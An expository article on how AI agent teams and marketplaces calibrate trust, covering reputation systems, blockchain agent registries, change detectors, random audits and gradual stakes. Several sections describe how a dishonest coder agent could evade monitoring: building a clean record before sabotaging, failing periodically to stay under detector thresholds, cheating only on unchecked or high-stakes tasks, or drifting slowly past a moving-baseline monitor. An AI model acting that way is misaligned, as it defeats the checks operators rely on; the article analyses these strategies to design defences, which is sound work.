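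The favourite carrier soon ran out of capacity and raised its price. Agents then tried cheap carriers without reviews, whose ratings approached their true reliability within the month. Final market concentration still varied widely between simulated markets, but it varied just as much when agents could see the carriers' true reliability. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from differences between the carriers in each market, and little from lucky early ratings.

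Coding agents may lack this safeguard, because an operator can often meet extra demand by running more copies of a popular agent. Newcomers can still catch up if the market responds quickly to quality. *Holos* (2026), which describes a market that assigns tasks to language-model agents, reports that a strong newcomer soon received more tasks than the agents already there. However, the developers ran this test themselves and deliberately used an excellent newcomer.

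### Newcomers and new identities

A newcomer with no record may be a good agent or a bad one that has changed its name. Good newcomers may never get a first task if planners give them little trust, but trusting newcomers readily lets a coder with a ruined record start over by registering again. Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that honest newcomers must face some disadvantage when new names are free.

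In the 1999 version of the paper, Friedman and Resnick model a large group that plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

When players have permanent names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, one can defect, earn a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer with a clean record. The group could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation.

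Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay *dues*. A newcomer cooperates, while established players sometimes defect against it. Anyone who cheats and takes a new name has to pay again. They prove that no equilibrium can do noticeably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The proof rests on two points:

- Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers. Otherwise, they would gain by cheating and starting again.
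- The least wasteful way to create this gap is for an established player to defect against a newcomer that cooperates. The newcomer's loss is then partly the other player's gain, so the pair's total falls from 2 to 1. It would fall to 0 if both defected.

The best average payoff per round is then close to 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. Dues waste about 5% of the possible gains if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 11% if they stay for five. Some initial distrust is therefore useful even if almost every newcomer is honest, because without it players would gain by cheating.

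An entry fee can replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheaters may also keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that certifies only one name per person in each community, without revealing whose name it is. Such a system would allow nearly full cooperation. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since one operator can create many agents.

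A good reputation can also tempt an agent to cheat. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a better and longer record brings an agent more business, which also increases what it can take by cheating once. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 more per week under its established name than under a new one, and would need eight weeks to rebuild its reputation. Cheating would lose it at most 80 in future earnings, so it would gain by cheating on a job that lets it take 100. If it also forfeited a deposit of 30, it would do better to stay honest. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

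### Marketplaces and registries for AI agents

In experiments, language-model agents strongly prefer whoever makes the first offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had agents order food or hire contractors for customers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and usually ignored the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. But the order of search results made little difference to the stronger models.

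A fast seller could therefore win the first customers and, in a market with ratings, the first ratings. But Bansal and colleagues did not test whether this advantage builds up, because none of their agents learned from earlier purchases. The models they tested are at least about a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It specifies three registries, for agents' identities, client feedback, and independent checks of agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

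| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Average feedback records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

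Most rated agents have so few ratings that the first few largely determine their average. Adding another rating typically costs less than six cents. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number, so someone can move an agent's average from m to τ with a single rating of (n + 1)τ − nm, where n is the number of existing ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

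Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. The shared funding suggests that one person controls the accounts but doesn't prove it. Like copied reports, reviews from these accounts may all come from one source.

ERC-8004's designers did not intend the raw average to measure trust. The specification requires callers to name the reviewers they want to count, and the designers expected other services to rate those reviewers. A caller's list works much like the trusted set in EigenTrust, and two callers with different lists could keep seeing different scores for the same agent. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected reviewer ratings did not yet exist, and they saw no live deployment of the registry for independent checks, so these safeguards remained untested.

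The study also doesn't show whether a good early score brings an agent more work, because Xiong and colleagues did not measure how scores affect later choices. They found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different blockchains, so early judgements don't seem to carry over from one blockchain to another.

*Anduin* (2026) proposes basing reputation on payments instead of ratings. Buyers get recommendations drawn from the choices of other buyers who have paid the same providers. A new provider has no reputation until at least one of those buyers adopts it, so the newcomer problem remains. A new buyer starts getting recommendations after a single payment, so its first purchase could influence which providers it hears about next.

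## How to detect trust that no longer fits the partner

The logs of a team of agents usually show who delegated to whom, who checked whose work, and what the checks found. An operator can't read trust estimates from these logs, but four kinds of misplaced trust leave a pattern in them.

| Problem | Pattern in the logs | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Few checks on a partner, although a random sample of its accepted work contains many errors | Errors do little harm and checks are expensive |
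| Under-trust | Many checks that find few errors, or a partner that never gets a task | A single error would do great harm |
| Spreading suspicion | One partner fails, and checks increase on others whose results haven't changed | The partners share a model or tool that caused the failure |
| Unresponsive trust | As many checks after ten successes as after ten failures | The results came from a different kind of task |

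The costs determine what error rate is too high for accepting work unchecked. In the planner's example, accepting work unchecked costs least if less than a third of it is wrong. A planner that checks everything is therefore under-trusting if the error rate is below a third, and one that accepts everything is over-trusting if the rate is above a third. A planner that checks 100 tasks and finds 10 errors spends 120, while accepting them all would have cost 50. The sample has to be random, because a planner that checks only difficult tasks will overestimate the coder's error rate.

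Even if an operator could see the estimates, a gap between trust and trustworthiness would be an unreliable warning sign. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for people working with AI systems, reports over-trust or under-trust when this gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would flag a planner that estimates a coder's trustworthiness at 0.7 when the true value is 0.9, although this planner accepts the work and loses nothing. It would miss a planner that estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.62, although that planner should be checking the work.

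Operators also need a reference point for the number of checks, such as Chen's memoryless baseline. Chen suggests that operators monitor who verifies whom while agents are running, because a burst of failures during an outage could keep agents checking too often well after the fault is gone. Operators could also use the logs to see whether suspicion has spread to partners that did not fail. That spread can be sensible if all the partners run on a model that has just received a faulty update.

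### Comparison with an ideal policy

Logs from real work seldom show what an agent should have done, because nobody knows the partner's true reliability. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem with 324 scenarios that state every cost and probability. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help the partner or take over.

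Chu and Huang calculate the best choice at every point by working backwards from the last decision. Let h be everything the model has been told and has seen so far. If all later choices are optimal, the expected cost of an action a is

Q\*(h, a) = expected cost now + Σₒ P(o | h, a) × V\*(h, a, o),

where o is the feedback that might follow and V\* is the lowest expected cost from then on. V\* is zero after the third decision. This reference policy is *Bayes-optimal*, because it updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then picks the action with the lowest expected total cost. The *regret* of an action is Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h), the amount it adds to the expected total.

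In one scenario, an agent has to complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, while a backup that always works costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change redraws the partner's ability at X, with good and bad equally likely.

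If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the software change then lowers it to 72.5%. That gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the final job, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the final job has an expected loss of 5.88, so the agent should use the backup. The result at Y does not affect this decision.

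Delegating the first job has an expected total cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for starting with the backup. The backup's regret is therefore 0.91, of which 0.68 comes from its higher immediate cost and 0.23 is the value of what the agent would have learned about X.

| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Average regret, as % of the range from best to worst action | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Paid more at first in order to learn (of 15) |
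|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7 | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2 | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The first column understates how well DeepSeek and Qwen judged their partners. Any answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. Of 972 decisions, DeepSeek lost 82 this way and Qwen lost 98. DeepSeek ranked second by average regret.

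The unnecessary tests come from scenarios in which the agent could pay to test one of two contributors before one of them might be replaced. In 32 of these scenarios, the best choice was not to test, but the seven models bought a test in 108 of 224 cases. In 61 of those 108 cases, no test result would have improved the agent's later decisions, so even a free test could not have lowered later costs.

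Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether models respond to evidence. In each pair, the agent's earlier actions were fixed in advance and identical, but the results or the rules behind them differed. The agent should choose differently in the two histories in 31 pairs and make the same choice in the other five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but Sonnet chose optimally in both histories in only 31 of them.

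In one pair of cases, a partner has worked under an ordinary contract. The agent should keep that contract if the work passed inspection and switch to a more expensive performance contract if it failed. Gemini and Sonnet switched to the performance contract after a pass and to an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to buy more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much in both cases. An operator who checked only whether they responded to failure would have missed the excess.

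Counting checks can also mislead, because the same model can look cautious or careless depending on how it is able to check. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always paid for an audit when the audit was a separate option and the best choice. It never made the best choice when it could learn the same thing by dividing up ordinary work so that each partner's result was visible.

These results come from short problems with known odds. The benchmark has only three decisions, so it can't show whether a model stops buying unnecessary tests once a partner has a long record, or whether an early failure leads to permanent distrust. Chu and Huang say longer tests would have to cover, among other things, gradual partner drift and how reputation builds up.

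### Why a long clean record delays detection

Suppose a planner starts from Beta(1, 1), sees the coder succeed 100 times in a row, and estimates its success rate at 101/102 = 0.99. A faulty update then lowers the true rate to 0.5. The planner accepts every task and learns each result afterwards, but its estimate remains above 2/3 for a long time. After 198 more results, half of them failures, the estimate is

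(1 + 100 + 99) / (2 + 100 + 198) = 200/300 = 2/3.

So the estimate takes about 200 tasks to fall below 2/3. On each task, the planner loses 0.5 compared with doing the work itself, or about 100 in total. The delay is roughly twice the length of the clean record, so after 1,000 successes it would be about 2,000 tasks.

With exponential smoothing and a learning rate of 0.1, the length of the record hardly matters. The estimate starts near 1, and after n more tasks it averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 2/3 at n = 11.

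A smoothed estimate can also cause false alarms. Three failures in a row lower it from 0.9 to 0.66, and a coder that still succeeds 90% of the time fails three times in a row about once every 1,100 tasks. Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 reduces the delay from 11 tasks to 5, but then two failures in a row are enough to cause a false alarm, and these occur about once every 110 tasks.

### A detector for sudden changes

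A planner can keep a slow, precise estimate of the coder's ability and run a separate detector for changes. The standard detector is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It has four steps.

1. **Choose two success rates.** One is the normal rate, here p₀ = 0.9, and the other is the rate after the change one wants to catch, here p₁ = 0.5.
2. **Score each result.** The score is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is after the change than before. A success scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, and a failure scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61.
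3. **Keep a running total that can't fall below zero.** After each result, new total = max(0, old total + score).
4. **Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.**

The third step solves the problem of the long record. After 100 successes the total is still zero, so the coder's past successes can't offset later failures.

The scores are easier to add by hand if we divide them by 0.59 and round, so that a failure adds 3 and a success subtracts 1. If the coder fails, succeeds, fails twice, succeeds and fails again, the total goes 3, 2, 5, 8, 7, 10. With a threshold of 9, the alarm comes on the sixth task. The next table gives exact averages for three thresholds, starting from a total of zero.

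| Threshold | Failures in a row that set off an alarm | Tasks until a false alarm, with a 0.9 coder | Tasks until detection, after a drop to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 92 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 515 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 4 | about 2,500 | 11.6 |

Raising the threshold by 3 delays detection by about three tasks but makes false alarms about five times rarer. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the general rule. If false alarms may occur at a rate of at most α per task, the delay is roughly |ln α| / D when α is small, where

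D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

is the average score per task after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a drop from 0.9 to 0.5, D is 0.51. For a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 it is only 0.044, so a detector set up for that smaller change takes more than eleven times as long. No other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same rate of false alarms, provided that the results are independent and both success rates are known.

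Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for coding agents. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classic detectors often need a known or simple baseline, which operators rarely have for the free-form output of language models. A coder that hasn't changed may also fail several related tasks in a row because one module is difficult. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how outputs depend on what came before, instead of treating each output separately.

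### When most results stay hidden

These delays are all measured in observed results. If errors in accepted work stay hidden and the planner checks only 5% of tasks, it sees about one result per 20 tasks. Smoothing then takes about 220 tasks to detect the drop, CUSUM with a threshold of 9 takes about 170, and the Beta rule takes about 4,000. If the planner checks nothing, no method will detect the drop, and over-trust locks in.

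*Who Drifted* (2026) measured a similar effect in monitors for language-model output. The researchers made the output worse at step 300 of a 1,200-step run. A monitor that used an expensive, reliable evaluation at every step missed the change in 2% of runs. The miss rate rose to 28% when the budget covered only 30% of these evaluations, and to half when it covered 20%. This change was hard to spot even with full evaluation, so a sharper drop should need fewer checks.

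When a partner's record gets worse, the judge may have changed rather than the partner. For example, if a planner's checking tool starts to reject correct code, the coder's record gets worse even though its work is as good as before. Running the tool on old tasks with known answers would reveal this.

A better algorithm can't make up for missing evidence. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, added simulated cheats to the rating network of Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace whose traders rate one another. The typical trader had only two ratings. With so few, even the best possible detector could reach an F1 score of only 0.451 against traders that mixed honest and dishonest behaviour. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the cheats and seldom accuses honest traders.) This ceiling applies to detectors that only count a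 trader's good and bad ratings. One that also uses who rated whom might do better.

### Partners that build trust in order to exploit it

A dishonest partner can wait until the planner trusts it before doing harm, whereas the timing of a faulty update doesn't depend on trust. Suppose a coder succeeds 100 times and then sabotages every task, and the planner finds out about each failure afterwards. Under the Beta rule with a neutral start, the estimate falls below 2/3 only after the 50th failure, by which time the planner has lost 250. Smoothing with a learning rate of 0.1 stops the sabotage after four failures, and CUSUM with a threshold of 9 stops it after three, however long the coder behaved well.

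A coder that deliberately fails every fourth task can evade both methods. The smoothed estimate then never falls below about 0.71, and the CUSUM total returns to zero after each failure. If all errors are equally harmful, this doesn't matter much, because accepting the work of a coder that is right 75% of the time is still the best option. But a coder that does small jobs well and fails only on large ones can do great harm despite a good overall success rate. The planner should therefore keep separate records for high-stakes tasks. If the coder can tell which tasks will be checked, its record on those tasks reveals little about the rest. A sign of this is that accepted work later proves to have more errors than the planner expected from the checks.

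None of these rules can stop a coder that cheats only once, on a task large enough to make it worthwhile, because they respond to past results and the first bad result comes too late. The planner has to limit in advance how much it stakes on a single unchecked task.

A monitor that updates its baseline for normal behaviour can also miss a partner that gets worse slowly. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) had five agents ask one another questions, and the answers to some of these questions changed over time. One agent was programmed to turn against the others at step 400 and give a useless stock phrase up to 75% of the time. The monitor tracked a summary of all the agents' answers and raised an alarm when that summary moved too far from its earlier average.

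The monitor repeatedly raised alarms over honest learning when the earlier average came from a fixed period near the beginning. Using the previous 200 steps instead stopped most of those alarms, and the monitor still caught an agent that turned within 10 steps. But it mostly missed an agent that took 800 steps to turn, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. Such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from chance. If a coder's success rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over 800 tasks, its average over the last 200 is never more than about 0.05 above its current rate.

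Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough defector can always evade a moving baseline of this kind, though there is some limit on how far it can shift the group. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag honest learning or miss slow attacks. The planner is in a better position because its costs set a fixed threshold, a success rate of 2/3, which a slow decline can't move. It only needs to know whether the coder is now below that threshold, not whether the coder has changed. This works only if checks give clear results. Helm and colleagues' monitor compared how similar the answers were, not whether they were right.

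A detector that adjusts its own threshold has the same weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM whose threshold moves until alarms occur at a rate chosen by the designer. If it keeps adjusting after a partner turns bad, the threshold will gradually rise until even the bad partner sets off alarms only at that rate. (The update formula as printed has the wrong sign. It raises the threshold after every step without an alarm, which would eventually silence the detector.)

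An alarm can cause lock-in if it never expires. In Butt's system, CUSUM flags a trader permanently, after which failures have six times the weight of successes and the trader's score can never exceed 0.30. This ranked cheats below honest traders somewhat more reliably than a simple moving average did. But three failures in a row are enough for a flag, and an honest coder with a 90% success rate will have such a run after about 1,100 tasks on average. If a planner used these rules and delegated only to coders with scores above 1/2, it would eventually drop every honest coder for good. The permanent flag hardly affects traders with two ratings each, but it would be a serious flaw in a team of agents that works together for months.

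### Telling lock-in from justified distrust

A planner that has stopped delegating produces the same log whether the coder is bad or the planner got unlucky with its first few tasks. To find out which, an operator needs a trial whose result the planner's current trust can't affect. The operator decides in advance how many tasks the coder will get and picks them at random from the planner's usual work. Someone then checks every result without knowing which agent did the task. The coder shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested.

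Suppose the planner estimates that the coder succeeds 40% of the time. The operator gives the coder 20 tasks and decides in advance to call it a case of lock-in if the coder gets at least 14 right. A coder that succeeds 90% of the time will pass this test 99.8% of the time, while one that succeeds 40% of the time will pass only 0.6% of the time. If the planner's estimate is correct, the trial leaves it about 4 units worse off than doing the tasks itself. If the coder's success rate is actually 90%, the trial leaves the planner about 16 units better off. Twenty tasks are too few to classify a coder whose success rate is close to 1/2, but with such a coder the planner loses little by choosing wrongly between delegating with checks and working alone.

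Fixing the number of tasks in advance matters because stopping early after a bad start would bring back the bias Denrell described, in which partners who were unlucky early keep their low averages. Chu and Huang's paired histories also prevent the model's trust from determining what evidence it receives, because the model did not choose the earlier actions. An operator can use such pairs to test for unresponsive trust by showing some copies of a planner a record of ten successes and others a record of ten failures, then comparing their choices.

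The trial has to be different if the partner's behaviour depends on how the planner treats it. An operator who only observed one of the two distrustful agents in the stag hunt would see it defect every time and conclude that the distrust was justified. The operator has to make one agent cooperate long enough to change the other's expectations, which took 14 rounds in the earlier example. If the other agent then starts to cooperate and continues after the forced cooperation ends, the old distrust was self-sustaining. If it still defects after many more rounds, the distrust was probably justified.

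## How to set initial trust and correct it later

An operator who connects a planner to a new coder can often choose the planner's starting belief about the coder's success rate. The natural choice is the average rate for similar coders, held more firmly the less their rates vary. But this can work poorly if the planner considers only the current task, because its starting belief also affects how much it will learn about the coder.

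### Choosing the starting belief

In a hypothetical market, some coders succeed 90% of the time and the rest 40%. The project has 100 tasks, and the planner learns of every error in the work it accepts. The table compares four starting beliefs by excess loss, the expected loss over the 100 tasks minus that of a planner that knew the coder's success rate.

| Starting belief | First choice | Excess loss, 0.9 coder | Excess loss, 0.4 coder |
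|---|---|---|---|
| Any estimate below 1/2 | Work alone | 150 | 0 |
| 0.6, loosely held: Beta(1.2, 0.8) | Check | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6, held more firmly: Beta(3, 2) | Check | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.8: Beta(4, 1) | Accept | 0.1 | 8.2 |

A planner that starts with a loosely held trust estimate of 0.6 checks the first task, and one failure on it is enough to end the partnership. Nearly all of the 17.5 loss comes from the 11% of runs in which the planner drops a good coder. Holding the same estimate more firmly raises the loss by about 1 with a bad coder and lowers it by about 14 with a good one.

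The planner's best start depends on the share of good coders. If fewer than about 1.4% are good, it does best by working alone. Between 1.4% and 7%, it does best with the loosely held estimate, and between 7% and 63%, with the firmer estimate of 0.6. Above 63%, it should begin by accepting the work.

The best starting belief can therefore be more optimistic than the facts justify. If 10% of coders are good, the average success rate is 0.45. A planner that starts from that average works alone and has an expected excess loss of 15. One that starts from Beta(3, 2) overestimates the typical coder, but its expected excess loss is only about 3. The optimism leads a short-sighted planner to run a few tests, which a planner that looked ahead would run anyway.

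Starting with high trust is safe here because mistakes surface, so a planner that overestimates the coder corrects its estimate as it uses the coder's work, as Denrell explains. If errors stay hidden, that correction doesn't happen, and the planner that starts from Beta(4, 1) accepts all 100 tasks from a coder that succeeds 40% of the time. It loses 100 more than it would by working alone. The planner that starts with a loosely held estimate of 0.6 also does badly, with an excess loss of about 40, because one lucky success makes it stop checking.

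A fixed trial period works better when errors stay hidden. The planner checks the coder's first ten tasks, whatever the results. If at least seven were right, it accepts the rest, and otherwise it works alone. The planner's excess loss is 8.7 with a coder that is right 90% of the time and 6.9 with one that is right 40% of the time.

The size of the loss from an undetected error also matters. If it is 22 instead of 5, accepting unchecked work is best only for coders that succeed more than 95% of the time. Even the 0.9 coder then needs permanent checking, and an optimistic start that skips the checks loses 13.2 per task with the 0.4 coder.

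### Starting with small stakes

A planner can also begin with tasks on which an error does little harm. If the coder is honest but unreliable, this lets the planner gather evidence with less risk, provided that success on these tasks predicts success on riskier ones. A dishonest coder is harder to test because it can choose when to cheat.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this problem for a principal and an agent. In each period the principal chooses a stake between 0 and 1, and the agent cooperates or betrays. If the agent cooperates, both sides benefit in proportion to the stake and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays, it gains x times the stake, the principal takes a loss, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x. An agent with a small x prefers to cooperate indefinitely, while one with a large x will eventually betray.

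The principal would like the bad agents to betray while the stakes are low. But if the stakes are about to rise quickly, a bad agent does better to wait. Take an agent with x = 20 that earns 1 per unit of stake by cooperating and values next period's payoffs at 90% of this period's. Betraying at stake α gives it 20α now. Waiting one period gives it α now and 0.9 × 20α′ later, where α′ is the next stake. It waits if

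α + 18α′ > 20α, or α′ > (19/18)α.

So this agent will betray early only if the stakes rise by about 5.6% or less per period. At 5.6%, they take about 85 periods to grow from 1% of the full stake to 100%. An agent with x = 12 is harder to expose, because it waits if the stakes rise by more than 1.9% per period. Slow growth hurts honest partners, who spend all that time on small jobs.

In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever the share of bad agents. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found a similar pattern for two partners that doubt each other and set the stakes jointly. Both models let the players revise their plans as they learn, which limits how fast screening can work. A principal that has just removed most bad agents wants to jump to full stakes, and the remaining bad agents wait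 for that jump. *Starting Small and Commitment* instead examines the most efficient equilibria, in which the good and bad types separate quickly. An operator that writes a fixed schedule into the planner's program may come closer to this case than a human manager, who can always reconsider.

Each increase in the stakes is risky. Halac (2013) models consultants and their clients and finds that the chance of a breakup falls as the relationship develops but may jump when the partners take on a riskier project. So it makes sense to check more for a while after each increase. Small stakes protect less against a coder that can cheat and re-register under a new name, though such a coder has to start small again each time.

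Experiments with people support raising the stakes gradually. James Andreoni, Michael Kuhn and Larry Samuelson had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice and choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. The players found the most profitable division, which put larger stakes in the second round, and gained more from it than players who were given the same division. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned groups to high stakes throughout, low stakes followed by a jump, or low stakes that rose gradually. When the stakes were high, the groups whose stakes had risen gradually coordinated best.

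### Growing a group slowly

The number of agents can start small too. In 2006, Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested this with students who played a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player's payoff in dollars was

0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 0.90. A player who chooses 7 loses 0.30 if someone else chooses 1, but choosing 1 guarantees a gain of 0.30. In earlier experiments with this kind of game, 86% of pairs reached the best outcome by the fifth round, while groups of six or more nearly always had someone who chose the lowest level.

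Weber ran five sessions with fixed groups of 12, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all of them. In another nine sessions, the group began as a pair and grew to 12, almost always by one person at a time. Newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. Five of these nine groups kept the lowest effort at 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five reached 7. In three further sessions, the newcomers knew nothing of the group's past, and the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time each group had eight members.

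The evidence is only suggestive when each session counts as one observation, with one-sided p-values just below 0.1 for the comparison with fixed groups and below 0.07 for the comparison with uninformed newcomers. The mechanism also differs from Watson's. Slow growth works here by keeping everyone's expectations high. There are no bad partners to expose, because nobody in this game gains by betraying the others.

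Growth sometimes failed even when newcomers knew the history. In three of the nine groups, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group reached 12 members. Players in one of these groups seem to have learned to expect the lowest effort to drop by one whenever someone joined, and acted on that expectation. In a separate experiment, Weber let one participant in each group, the manager, decide when to add members. All four managers first grew their groups too fast. Two then started again more slowly, and their groups of 12 held the lowest effort at 6 in one case and 7 in the other.

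For a team of AI agents, this suggests adding one agent at a time, giving it the team's record, and telling the others that it has the record. Adding each agent only once the team is working well may be better than following a fixed timetable.

Weber doesn't show how to fix a large group that is already stuck, but people may solve the problem themselves if they can leave. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members exit in a similar game where larger groups could earn more. In most communities, large groups with efficient outcomes came to dominate. Small groups whose members trusted one another formed first, didn't overreact to occasional dips in effort, and eventually won over the doubters.

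### Random audits and trial tasks

When an agent's level of trust no longer matches how trustworthy its partner is, the right correction depends on what keeps trust at that level. The main evidence for different corrections comes from different sources.

| Correction | What it changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits and trial tasks | Which results the planner sees | Pricing models; a feedback experiment with people |
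| Forgiveness | How an agent responds to a defection | Game theory |
| Shorter memory | How long a failure counts | Repeated games between language models |
| Reset or rewritten record | What the agents believe happened | A trust game between language models |
| Changed payoffs | How much trust cooperation requires | Experiments with people |
| A committed cooperator | What the partner experiences | A mathematical model |

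A random audit corrects hidden over-trust. The planner accepts most tasks but checks each one with a fixed probability, say 5%. With a 0.9 coder, a checked task costs 1.2 and an accepted one 0.5. The average cost per task is therefore

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.535,

so the audits cost 0.035 per task.

Now suppose the coder's success rate falls to 0.5 and its errors stay hidden. The planner then loses 2.5 per task by accepting everything, compared with 2 by working alone, and without audits it would never detect the drop. With 5% audits and the CUSUM detector from the previous section, it notices after about 170 tasks. During those tasks it loses 0.475 per task more than by working alone, or 81 in total. Without audits, it would lose 500 more than by working alone over the 1,000 tasks after the drop, so the audits reduce its losses by about 420. Running the same audits over 1,000 tasks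 before the drop adds only 35 to its losses.

The best audit rate depends on how often partners change. With a rate r, the audits cost 0.7r per task while the coder is good, and the delay after a drop costs about 4.25/r. If a drop comes once every T tasks on average, the total is smallest when

r = √(4.25 / 0.7T) ≈ √(6.1/T).

This gives an audit rate of 5% if a drop happens about every 2,400 tasks. If drops happen a quarter as often, half as many audits are enough. The formula leaves out false alarms, which the detector would raise about once every 10,000 tasks at a 5% audit rate. Far higher audit rates can do more harm than the errors, as in Chen's game, where some agents died because they kept checking and waited too long.

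A dishonest coder can defeat audits it can predict. If audits are unpredictable, it weighs the gain G from cheating undetected against the value V of the future work it would lose if caught. At an audit rate of r, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − r)G > rV. An audit rate of 5% therefore deters the coder only if V is at least 19 times G, which is unlikely if the coder can easily return under a new name.

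Trial tasks also correct under-trust. A planner that has stopped delegating gives the coder one task in 20, picked at random, and checks the result. If the coder's success rate is 0.4, each trial loses 0.2 compared with working alone, so the policy loses 0.01 per task. If the rate is 0.9, a planner that started from Beta(1.2, 0.8) and dropped the coder after one failure will usually see a success on the first trial. That raises its estimate from 0.40 to 0.55, and it starts delegating again, which gains up to 1.5 per task. A dishonest coder can behave well in the trials and cheat later, but the checks prevent it from doing damage during the trials.

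### Forgiveness

Audits and trials change what an agent sees, while forgiveness changes how it responds to a bad result, even if its estimate of its partner stays the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that plays *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. When two such agents play each other, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, they cooperate only half the time in the long run.

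*Generous tit for tat* cooperates after a defection with some probability g. When both agents play it, their long-run rate of cooperation with an error rate ε is

c = (ε + (1 − 2ε)g) / (1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − g)).

With ε = 1%, forgiving one defection in ten raises cooperation from 50% to 92%, and forgiving one in three raises it to 97%.

More generosity makes exploitation more rewarding. Suppose each agent gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. If a generous agent cooperates with probability g after a defection, a partner that always defects earns 2g per round, compared with about 1 from cooperating, so it gains by defecting if g is above one half. At g = 0.1, the partner earns only 0.2 per round and the generous agent loses 0.1.

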